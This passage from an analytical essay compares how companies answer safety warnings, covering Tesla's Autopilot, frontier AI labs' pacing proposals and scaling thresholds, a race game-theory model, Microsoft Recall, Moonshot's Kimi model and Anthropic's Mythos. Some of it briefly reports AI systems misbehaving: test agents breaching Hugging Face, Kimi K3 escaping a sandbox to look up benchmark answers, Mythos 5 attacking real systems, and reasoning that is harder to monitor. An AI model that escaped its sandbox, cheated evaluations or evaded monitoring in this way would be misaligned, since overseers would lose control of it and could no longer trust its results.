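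The size of the award matters for deterrence because not every injured person sues and wins. Suppose Tesla's fair share of the harm was $43 million. If every comparable crash led to a judgment, paying that amount each time would be enough to make the company take the harm into account. If only some do, each award has to be larger to make up for the rest. At $243 million per judgment, Tesla would pay its fair share on average if about 18% of such crashes led to judgments (43 ÷ 243). At $172 million, the figure is 25%. Without punitive damages, every crash would have to lead to a judgment.

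Delay weakens the deterrent further. More than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, long enough for the managers who approved a design to have changed jobs. The families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT may face a similar wait.

### Tesla's defense

Tesla has argued that it told drivers to pay attention, and it did, both in the manual and on the car's screen. But the evidence that drivers followed this instruction is poor. The Culver City driver told investigators he had received a manual but never read it. In a statement attached to the Williston report, board member Christopher Hart wrote that very few owners read the manual, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead people to think they didn't need to pay attention at all. NHTSA also objected to the name and found that Autosteer switched itself off when drivers tried to adjust the steering, which could discourage them from taking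 part in the driving.

Some drivers would defeat almost any safeguard. The NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a Texas house, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Tesla was also less unusual in 2017, when the NTSB first gave its advice, than NHTSA's later finding suggests. Cars from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo also used force on the steering wheel to monitor drivers' attention at the time.

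The company's second argument is that Autopilot crashes less often per mile than the average human driver. NHTSA found that Tesla's data could not establish the true crash rate. Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would make its cars look more than five times as safe as they are. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids much of that problem, because the same undercount affects both.

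Tesla's published comparison of crash rates does not correct for the type of road. Suppose that human drivers have one crash per million miles on freeways and three on other roads, and that Autopilot is equally safe on each. If 90% of Autopilot's miles are on freeways, it will have 1.2 crashes per million miles (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3). If only 30% of human drivers' miles are on freeways, they will have 2.4 (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3). Autopilot would appear twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes. Tesla's claim that Autopilot is safer could still be correct, but the published rates are not enough to establish it.

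After the verdict, Tesla said the decision would set back automotive safety and endanger work on "life-saving technology," according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Automation may well save many lives eventually, as Hart also believed, but the NTSB classified both parts of Autopilot as convenience features, and Tesla's manual describes the cruise control similarly. Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings are separate systems, so restricting Autopilot would not remove them. On the Williston model, turning on Autosteer disabled a safety feature that steers a drifting car away from a vehicle in the next lane.

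A restriction could still make some drivers less safe, because a driver who is going to look at a phone anyway may be better protected with Autosteer, even on an ordinary road. Measuring that benefit would require the mileage data that NHTSA lacked.

### Which pressure changed the product

| Pressure | Date | What Tesla did next | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston crash and the first federal investigations | May–July 2016 | Shortened the warning intervals and added a temporary lockout | 4–5 months after the crash |
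| NTSB recommendations | September 2017 | Disputed the road limits; sent no formal reply on monitoring | Still no reply after 4 years |
| New NHTSA investigation | August 2021 | Improved detection of parked emergency vehicles | About 6 weeks |
| NHTSA's findings, presented to Tesla | October 2023 | Filed the recall | 8 weeks |
| Jury verdict | August 2025 | Appealed | Undecided |

The regulator's power to compel a recall produced the largest documented change. NHTSA never had to order the recall, because Tesla filed it after the meetings. But Tesla had received similar findings from the NTSB six years earlier and had not acted on them in the same way. Once NHTSA had built its case, Tesla took eight weeks to file. Most of the delay came earlier, while NHTSA was deciding whether to investigate and then gathering evidence.

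The recommendations may have helped indirectly. The NTSB had asked NHTSA to examine whether Autopilot's design made misuse foreseeable, and NHTSA eventually did so and agreed with much of the board's analysis. Between the Culver City crash and August 2019, Tesla shortened one warning interval, although there is no evidence that it did so because of the recommendations.

Publicity alone had little effect. In October 2021 the NTSB's new chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, criticizing him for offering more drivers a trial version of "Full Self-Driving" software before fixing what she called "the very design shortcomings" behind earlier deaths (Insurance Journal (2021)). No change to Autopilot can be traced to that letter. Notion repaired its assistant on the day a researcher embarrassed the company, but that repair did not make the product less appealing. The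 Culver City driver told investigators he had picked a Tesla because of Autopilot, and a version that kept prompting him to pay attention or did not work on some roads might have been harder to sell.

The verdict cannot have caused the recall, because it came 20 months later. The prospect of damages may have had some influence, since the Key Largo lawsuit had been pending since 2021. Tesla also faced a possible halt to its California sales over how it marketed Autopilot, which it had avoided by February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). That threat will make it hard to isolate the verdict's effect on later versions.

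Tesla's delay fits its incentives and a sincere belief that Autopilot was already safer than human drivers. Lost information explains almost none of the delay, because the company took part in the Williston investigation and the NTSB addressed its recommendations to Tesla by name. Tesla could have tested its belief about Autopilot's safety by giving outside researchers its crash and mileage data, broken down by type of road.

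## AI labs that forecast catastrophe and keep building

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, largely agree with the people warning them about the biggest risk in their field, whereas Tesla answered its warnings by insisting that Autopilot was safe. The labs' founders and scientists say publicly that AI systems could escape their developers' control and do catastrophic harm, yet the labs keep building more capable ones. Because that harm has not happened, hindsight cannot distort judgments of the forecasts, but nobody knows yet whether they are right. Warnings getting lost before they reach decision-makers can explain very little here, because several of the people giving the warning run the companies.

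### What lab leaders have forecast

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly."

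Statements like these describe an outcome but not how it would happen, so an engineer could do little with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was more specific and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no worse behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

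Amodei's forecast period runs from March to September 2027, but the forecast will be hard to score because he was predicting what agents would be able to do. If no botnet appears, the agents may have been too weak, or the labs may have controlled them better.

Lab leaders also do not say that their own companies will probably cause a disaster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) rejects "doomerism" and calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% but considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Someone can consistently hold both views and keep working at a lab, but the case for continuing then depends on noticing in time when models stop being low-risk.

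### From a petition to a speed limit

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed. The signatories wrote that labs could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They added that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ..." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary and were not yet asking for one.

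In a company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI wrote that AI might eventually speed up development so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement." Altman said much the same on a podcast, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In his September essay, Amodei supported slowing AI development now rather than eventually. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because current models are capable enough to study. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that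 the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's to check whether it was keeping its promises. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, those countries' governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally difficult because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

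According to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), the labs' warnings ran into "political intransigence in Washington." AI legislation was still largely stalled at the end of November, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that to change when Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January.

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside each lab, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, among other measures. The speed limit would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei also suggested letting the government block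 training or releases. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for limits the same day, and OpenAI's said that labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. VandeHei and Allen's column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) carried the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!"

Anthropic also imposed some limits on itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and that it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Perhaps Anthropic thinks it can't wait much longer while its rivals have promised nothing similar. Its share price rose about 8% that morning, so investors evidently did not think the delay would do it much harm.

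These steps slow the work slightly but do not stop it. Amodei says that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He also writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it. Anthropic did define a different promise in advance, and that one has already proved difficult to apply.

### Anthropic's own threshold

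Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the wording in force since July 2026. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic has to observe or expect its models improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation has to be a plausible cause of the increase.

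In August, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

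METR published its own conclusions on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range is so wide, an estimate of 1.97 is weak evidence that the true figure is below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

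METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's reasoning on the subject once before, in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This fits the policy, which counts both expected and observed acceleration. Anthropic therefore applied its rule, about three months after publishing a figure that gave readers the impression it had more room than it did.

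The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details "could accelerate other AI developers." That is a fair concern for a company that wants the field to slow down, but it would also be a convenient reason for a company protecting its lead. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

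Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in this project, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If computing power keeps growing as before, raising the total from two units to four means algorithmic progress has to triple. On other assumptions it might only have to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and in a simple model where experiments and labor matter equally, effective labor has to grow by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, which is between four and nine times. Cotra's best guess is about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12. The two figures are surprisingly close, though each step of the argument is debatable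 and self-reports of productivity are notoriously unreliable.

If the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a lab may have only months between noticing it and needing to act. Annual or even quarterly reports would then be too infrequent to serve as a warning.

### Why skipping a precaution can pay

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described the underlying problem in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), when there was hardly any race to observe. In their mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how much care to take, which slows it down. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. The danger grows the more each team dislikes the prospect of a rival winning. It also tends to grow with the number of teams, and it is worst when cutting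 corners affects who wins more than skill does.

A two-lab example shows how this works. The lab that finishes first wins a prize worth 100. If both labs are equally careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips a costly precaution, that lab wins 80% of the time. Each skipped precaution also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each lab 200, so it adds 10 to each lab's expected loss. The table gives Lab A's expected payoff first.

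| | Lab B takes care | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A takes care** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **Lab A skips** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

If Lab B takes care, Lab A gets 50 by taking care and 70 by skipping (80 minus 10). If Lab B skips, Lab A gets 10 by taking care (20 minus 10) and 30 by skipping (50 minus 20). Skipping is better by 20 either way. Lab B reasons the same way, so both skip and get 30 each, though both would have gotten 50 by taking care. Neither lab is biased, uninformed or indifferent to the disaster. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

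The result depends on how bad the lab thinks the disaster would be. Skipping precautions raises its expected prize money by 30 but adds an expected loss equal to 5% of the harm it would suffer in the disaster. Skipping them is therefore worthwhile only if the lab puts that harm below 600, or six times the prize. A leader who expected to die in the disaster might well put it higher, and would then take precautions whatever the rival did.

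But the calculation changes again if the leader also fears the rival's victory. Suppose Lab A values losing the race at -100 instead of 0. Winning is now 200 better than losing, so skipping gains 60 and remains the better choice until the loss from a disaster exceeds 1,200. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first has this effect. The fear may be entirely justified, but it still raises the risk that a lab will accept in order to win.

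People outside the labs fare worst. If they would lose 10,000 in a disaster, each skipped precaution adds 500 to their expected loss, five times the value of the whole prize. Skipping a precaution changes which lab is likely to win the prize but does not make the prize larger.

A penalty of more than 20 for each skip would make taking care the better choice for both labs, and lab leaders are asking for roughly this when they call for regulation. Mutual promises could also work if each lab could immediately detect when the other skipped and do the same. Lab A would then expect 50 for each lab if it took care and 30 for each if it skipped, so it would take care. Embedded evaluators might make such promises believable.

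Armstrong and his colleagues add that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. If a lab knows exactly how close its rival is, it also knows how much care it would have to give up to stay ahead. An evaluator's report that a lab is keeping its precautions should therefore calm a race, but a report that the lab is improving twice as fast as before could intensify it. METR has to report on both precautions and progress, so the case for some of Anthropic's redactions is stronger than the company's critics acknowledge.

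The example leaves out several reasons a lab might take precautions. Some precautions improve the product, because customers prefer a model that does what they ask. Labs also make such choices repeatedly, so they have reputations to protect. Lab A would have no reason to adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait if its rivals skipped the precaution, so Anthropic either loses very little by waiting or cares about more than the payoffs in the table. Several labs have also held back a model or a capability at some loss to themselves.

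### Clauses about rivals

Under two labs' safety frameworks, the precautions a lab takes can depend on what its competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

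Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed the company to lower the required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, the same capability threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Kaplan told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

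Labs revise these documents often, and Axios reported after the July breach that OpenAI planned to rewrite its own. The changes have not all gone in one direction. OpenAI still followed its framework in August 2026, when it paused some training because of Astra's hacking ability.

The clauses depend on an argument about marginal risk, the amount of danger that one company's decision adds to what already exists. The argument is sound for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already plan an attack with a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model helps them little. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. In the two-lab example, Lab B's recklessness doesn't make Lab A's system safer, and the second skipped precaution adds the same 5 points as the first. A company whose framework treated the two risks separately could relax its rules on misuse when a rival did and keep its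 rules on loss of control.

A clause like this can encourage care. If Lab B knows that Lab A will match any shortcut, it can hope for a payoff of only 30 instead of 70. This works only if the shortcut is visible and the response is quick and limited. If a rumor about a competitor is enough to trigger the clause, one lab's carelessness, or mere suspicion of it, could release all the labs from their promises. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts and announce the change is a useful protection, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that requirement.

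### The OpenAI dismissals

Promises that depend on outside checking also depend on the employees who work with the outsiders. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff (cited in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, had co-led OpenAI's safety cases program and, by the three researchers' account, coined the term "pacing" that the July petition made popular. The petition had 394 signatures from OpenAI employees, about a third of the total.

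OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but has not made the details public. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also denies having abandoned its safety commitment.

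Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story to The Information about a new model whose reasoning was harder to monitor. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He maintains that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation at the time. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

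OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

Outsiders cannot check either side's account. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing more confidential material or the people involved. The researchers have described their conduct in enough detail for OpenAI to dispute specific points, but it has answered only in general terms. Both accounts could be partly true. If the rules changed during the investigation, Korbak could have followed them as he understood them but broken them under OpenAI's interpretation.

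Whoever is right about the dismissals, an engineer who sees a colleague escorted out of the building after working with an outside evaluator, without knowing the offense, will be more careful about what to tell evaluators. OpenAI had promised on September 12 to give such evaluators access like an employee's. Korbak and colleagues asked it to keep that promise and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI could clarify those rules without conceding anything about the dismissals.

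Others left voluntarily. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken," according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

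### Should a careful lab stay in the race?

Amodei answers that the risk from AI depends on who builds it and how, and that many companies and countries can build it. In his view, if the most careful developer left, the others would continue without its example. A lab at the frontier can develop safety methods for others to copy, and it can show that caution is compatible with commercial success. He calls this a "race to the top" and gives hiring as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

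Events in September offer some evidence for Amodei's strategy. Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators, and Altman made a similar promise the same day. Amodei also acknowledges the main difficulty, that his strategy works best for the leading company and being in the lead speeds up the whole field. A careful lab does more good than harm only if it removes more risk by improving its rivals' habits than it adds by making everyone go faster. Nobody has measured either amount. METR's finding suggests that the added risk has grown, at least at Anthropic, since a company that has doubled its own rate of progress puts more pressure on its competitors.

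Others think the danger itself is exaggerated, and they have good evidence. People have forecast disasters from AI for many years without one happening. The Hugging Face agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei concedes. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models in July to be low, and the acceleration it found concerns well-specified tasks, which may be a poor guide to the messier work of inventing something new. If the risk in the two-lab example were ten times smaller, at 0.5 percentage points for each skipped precaution, both labs would still skip, but each would end up with 48 instead of 30, so they would lose almost nothing by racing. Everyone else's expected loss would also be ten times smaller, but with 10,000 at stake it would still be 50 for each skipped precaution, half of the prize.

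Lab leaders can't easily use this defense, because they have said the opposite. A leader who puts the chance of things going very badly at 25% needs a different reason to keep building.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a large company a small share of its revenue but could ruin a start-up. A mandatory delay could also preserve the companies' ranking at the time the law takes effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does not favor deregulation but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion.

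A rule can benefit its author and still be a good rule, so its details matter more than the author's motive. Requiring companies to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one would mostly restrain those that have such a model, and wouldn't delay a start-up without one. Sacks's objection applies better to mandatory audits, but a law could answer much of it by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier. Karpf reaches a different conclusion from Sacks. He thinks the industry should not be trusted to set its own pace, which is an argument for having someone other than Amodei write the rules.

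In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is strongest where staff have little influence over decisions. Their presence then reassures customers and regulators, and their work makes the models more useful and so easier to sell, while the company builds at the pace it would have chosen anyway. Amodei's story about hiring also supports leaving, though he might not draw that conclusion. If companies change their practices to attract a few candidates, they should also respond when many employees leave and say why.

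The argument against resigning is that outsiders know very little. METR could assess Anthropic only because people there showed it the evidence, and the investigators at OpenAI needed someone like Korbak to help them navigate the records. A lab whose worried employees had all resigned would have fewer people who could recognize a warning and none inclined to stop the work because of it. A single engineer is also easy to replace, so a resignation has the same weakness as a unilateral pause unless many people resign together.

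## Warnings that were heeded and warnings that proved wrong

It is too early to judge the labs' forecasts of catastrophe, but many other warnings about technology have had time to come true or fail. The best-known cases are subject to selection bias, because the outcome of a warning influences whether people study it. Cline's unanswered emails and OpenAI's June alert, for example, drew attention only because a break-in followed.

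Suppose organizations receive 1,000 specific warnings, of which 20 are sound. They act on 200 and ignore the other 800, and they identify the sound ones no better than chance.

| | 20 sound warnings | 980 mistaken warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations act on 200 | 4 disasters averted | 196 precautions wasted |
| Organizations ignore 800 | 16 disasters | 784 warnings forgotten |

An investigator who studies the 16 disasters will find a sound warning before each one and may conclude that organizations should listen more. Nobody investigates the 784 mistaken warnings that the same organizations were right to ignore. Nothing goes wrong in any of the 200 cases in the top row, so the four successes look just like the 196 unnecessary precautions.

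Heeded warnings are also harder to find. An engineer who talks a manager out of a bad design rarely makes the news, so most known examples involve a company that resisted at first or wanted credit for its caution.

### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, as a main feature of its new Copilot+ PCs, which were due to go on sale on June 18. Recall took a screenshot every few seconds so that users could search for anything they had seen on the computer. It also extracted the text from each image and saved it in an ordinary database file (Willison, 2024). The data was supposed to be encrypted and stay on the user's machine, but a news report quoted in Schneier's *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy* raised privacy concerns from the start.

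The security researcher Kevin Beaumont got Microsoft's Recall running before its launch. In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, he reported that two lines of code were enough to steal its data. According to MacRumors (2024), Microsoft had claimed that hackers could not extract the data remotely. Beaumont also tried a common type of malware that collects personal data. Microsoft's security software detected the malware, but by the time it responded, the Recall data had already been stolen. *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* adds that one user of a PC could read another's data without administrator rights.

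Microsoft backed down in two steps. On June 7, 18 days after the announcement, it said Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Windows’ Recall feature opt-in following cybersecurity concerns* (2024). A week later, it pulled Recall from the launch. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft fixes security problems for Windows Recall AI on version 24H2* (2024) reported that Microsoft wanted more time for testing.

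Microsoft redesigned Recall substantially. Its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), published that September, explains that Recall now encrypts its screenshots and text and processes them in an isolated part of the computer's memory. Users must prove their identity, normally with their face or a fingerprint, before searching, and they can remove the feature entirely. Microsoft's security team spent months attacking the new design, and an outside firm also tested it. Volunteers began trying it in November, and Microsoft released it generally on April 25, 2025, ten months late. Some critics remained unconvinced, and the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots by default that May.

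Beaumont's warning succeeded partly because he had shown that the theft worked, and anyone with the software could check. Microsoft also had a remedy, since Windows already included the encryption and sign-in tools that the redesign used. Because Recall was not yet on sale, no customer would lose a feature they relied on. Two years later, when Håkon Måløy reported his attack on Copilot for Word, the product already had paying users, and Microsoft had no complete fix.

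Microsoft also had unusually strong reasons to avoid another security scandal. On April 2, 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported that a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In early May, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The company's president, Brad Smith, testified to a House committee about the board's findings on June 13, the day Microsoft pulled Recall from the launch. Britain's privacy regulator was also asking questions.

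The censure cannot be the whole explanation, because Microsoft announced Recall seven weeks later with the flaws still in place. A general instruction to put security first did not lead anyone to fix this database in time, but it probably made the company quicker to retreat once Beaumont had shown what was wrong. In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Provides Update on Recall, Addresses Complaints*, the Windows executive Pavan Davuluri said that for people to get the full value of Recall, "they have to trust it."

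### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Microsoft could have repaired Recall even after releasing it, but Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had to take any precautions with Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. It planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify the model, and a developer cannot take weights back once people have downloaded them.

According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and it removed both while keeping the ordinary coding tasks. To measure the effect, it tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model had three attempts at each task and had to get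 its own code running on the target. The version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

Cutting the released model's hacking skills made it fail twice as often, but it could still exploit more than four in five flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's predecessor, K3, had exploited 33.3%. The new model would have gained 57 points over K3 without the cut, which reduced that gain by about a sixth.

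Whether the 9.5 points do good or harm depends on who is using the model. They slow down criminals, but also programmers trying to find the holes in an old system before criminals do, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help such defenders. The company seems to have given up little else. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of general coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

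Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had already reached 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro would add little to what criminals could download. This is the marginal-risk argument from the labs' safety frameworks. Its weakness is that the limit rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, so models could become more dangerous each year even if every developer stayed just behind the leader.

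The company had other reasons to be careful. K3 had escaped from a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the Chinese government had just proposed export controls on AI that generates malware. Moonshot's decision shows that a lab will accept a small, measured loss of ability under such pressure. It is weaker evidence of what a lab would do if caution meant its models would no longer be among the leading ones.

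### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, on April 7, 2026, it did not put the model on general sale. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), was that in tests the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that maintain important software, for security work, so that they could repair their systems before others had access to similar abilities.

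A footnote in the same document states that Anthropic's safety framework did not require this decision. The company deserves credit for going further than its own rules. But the framework would have allowed a release that Anthropic considered too dangerous, so the precaution depended on the judgment of whoever was in charge at the time.

The commercial cost is hard to determine. Nolan (2026) reports in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that Anthropic delayed sales of its best product and promised to cover the first $100 million of its partners' usage. But one security researcher told Nolan that the company probably lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to everyone. In that case, Anthropic gave up fewer sales than it seems. A professor of AI called the arrangement "pretty great brand-building" with corporate security chiefs. OpenAI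 was reportedly planning a similar restricted release, which reduced the risk that Anthropic would lose customers to it.

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $30 billion in early April to more than $47 billion by June 9, when the company released Fable 5, a public Mythos-class model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. Withholding Mythos did not ruin the company, though revenue might have grown faster if Mythos had been on sale.

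The delay was short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei put the delay at four months, presumably counting from late February, when staff began using an early version. The public version, Fable 5, passes risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, and Quartz reports that none found a method that worked universally.

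TechCentral.ie reported that critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's abilities to promote a product. Later events support the company on this point. Mythos 5, a successor, attacked real systems during tests at Irregular and the UK institute. Those tests ran without the usual safeguards, so they confirm the ability was real but cannot show how much damage an unrestricted release in April would have done.

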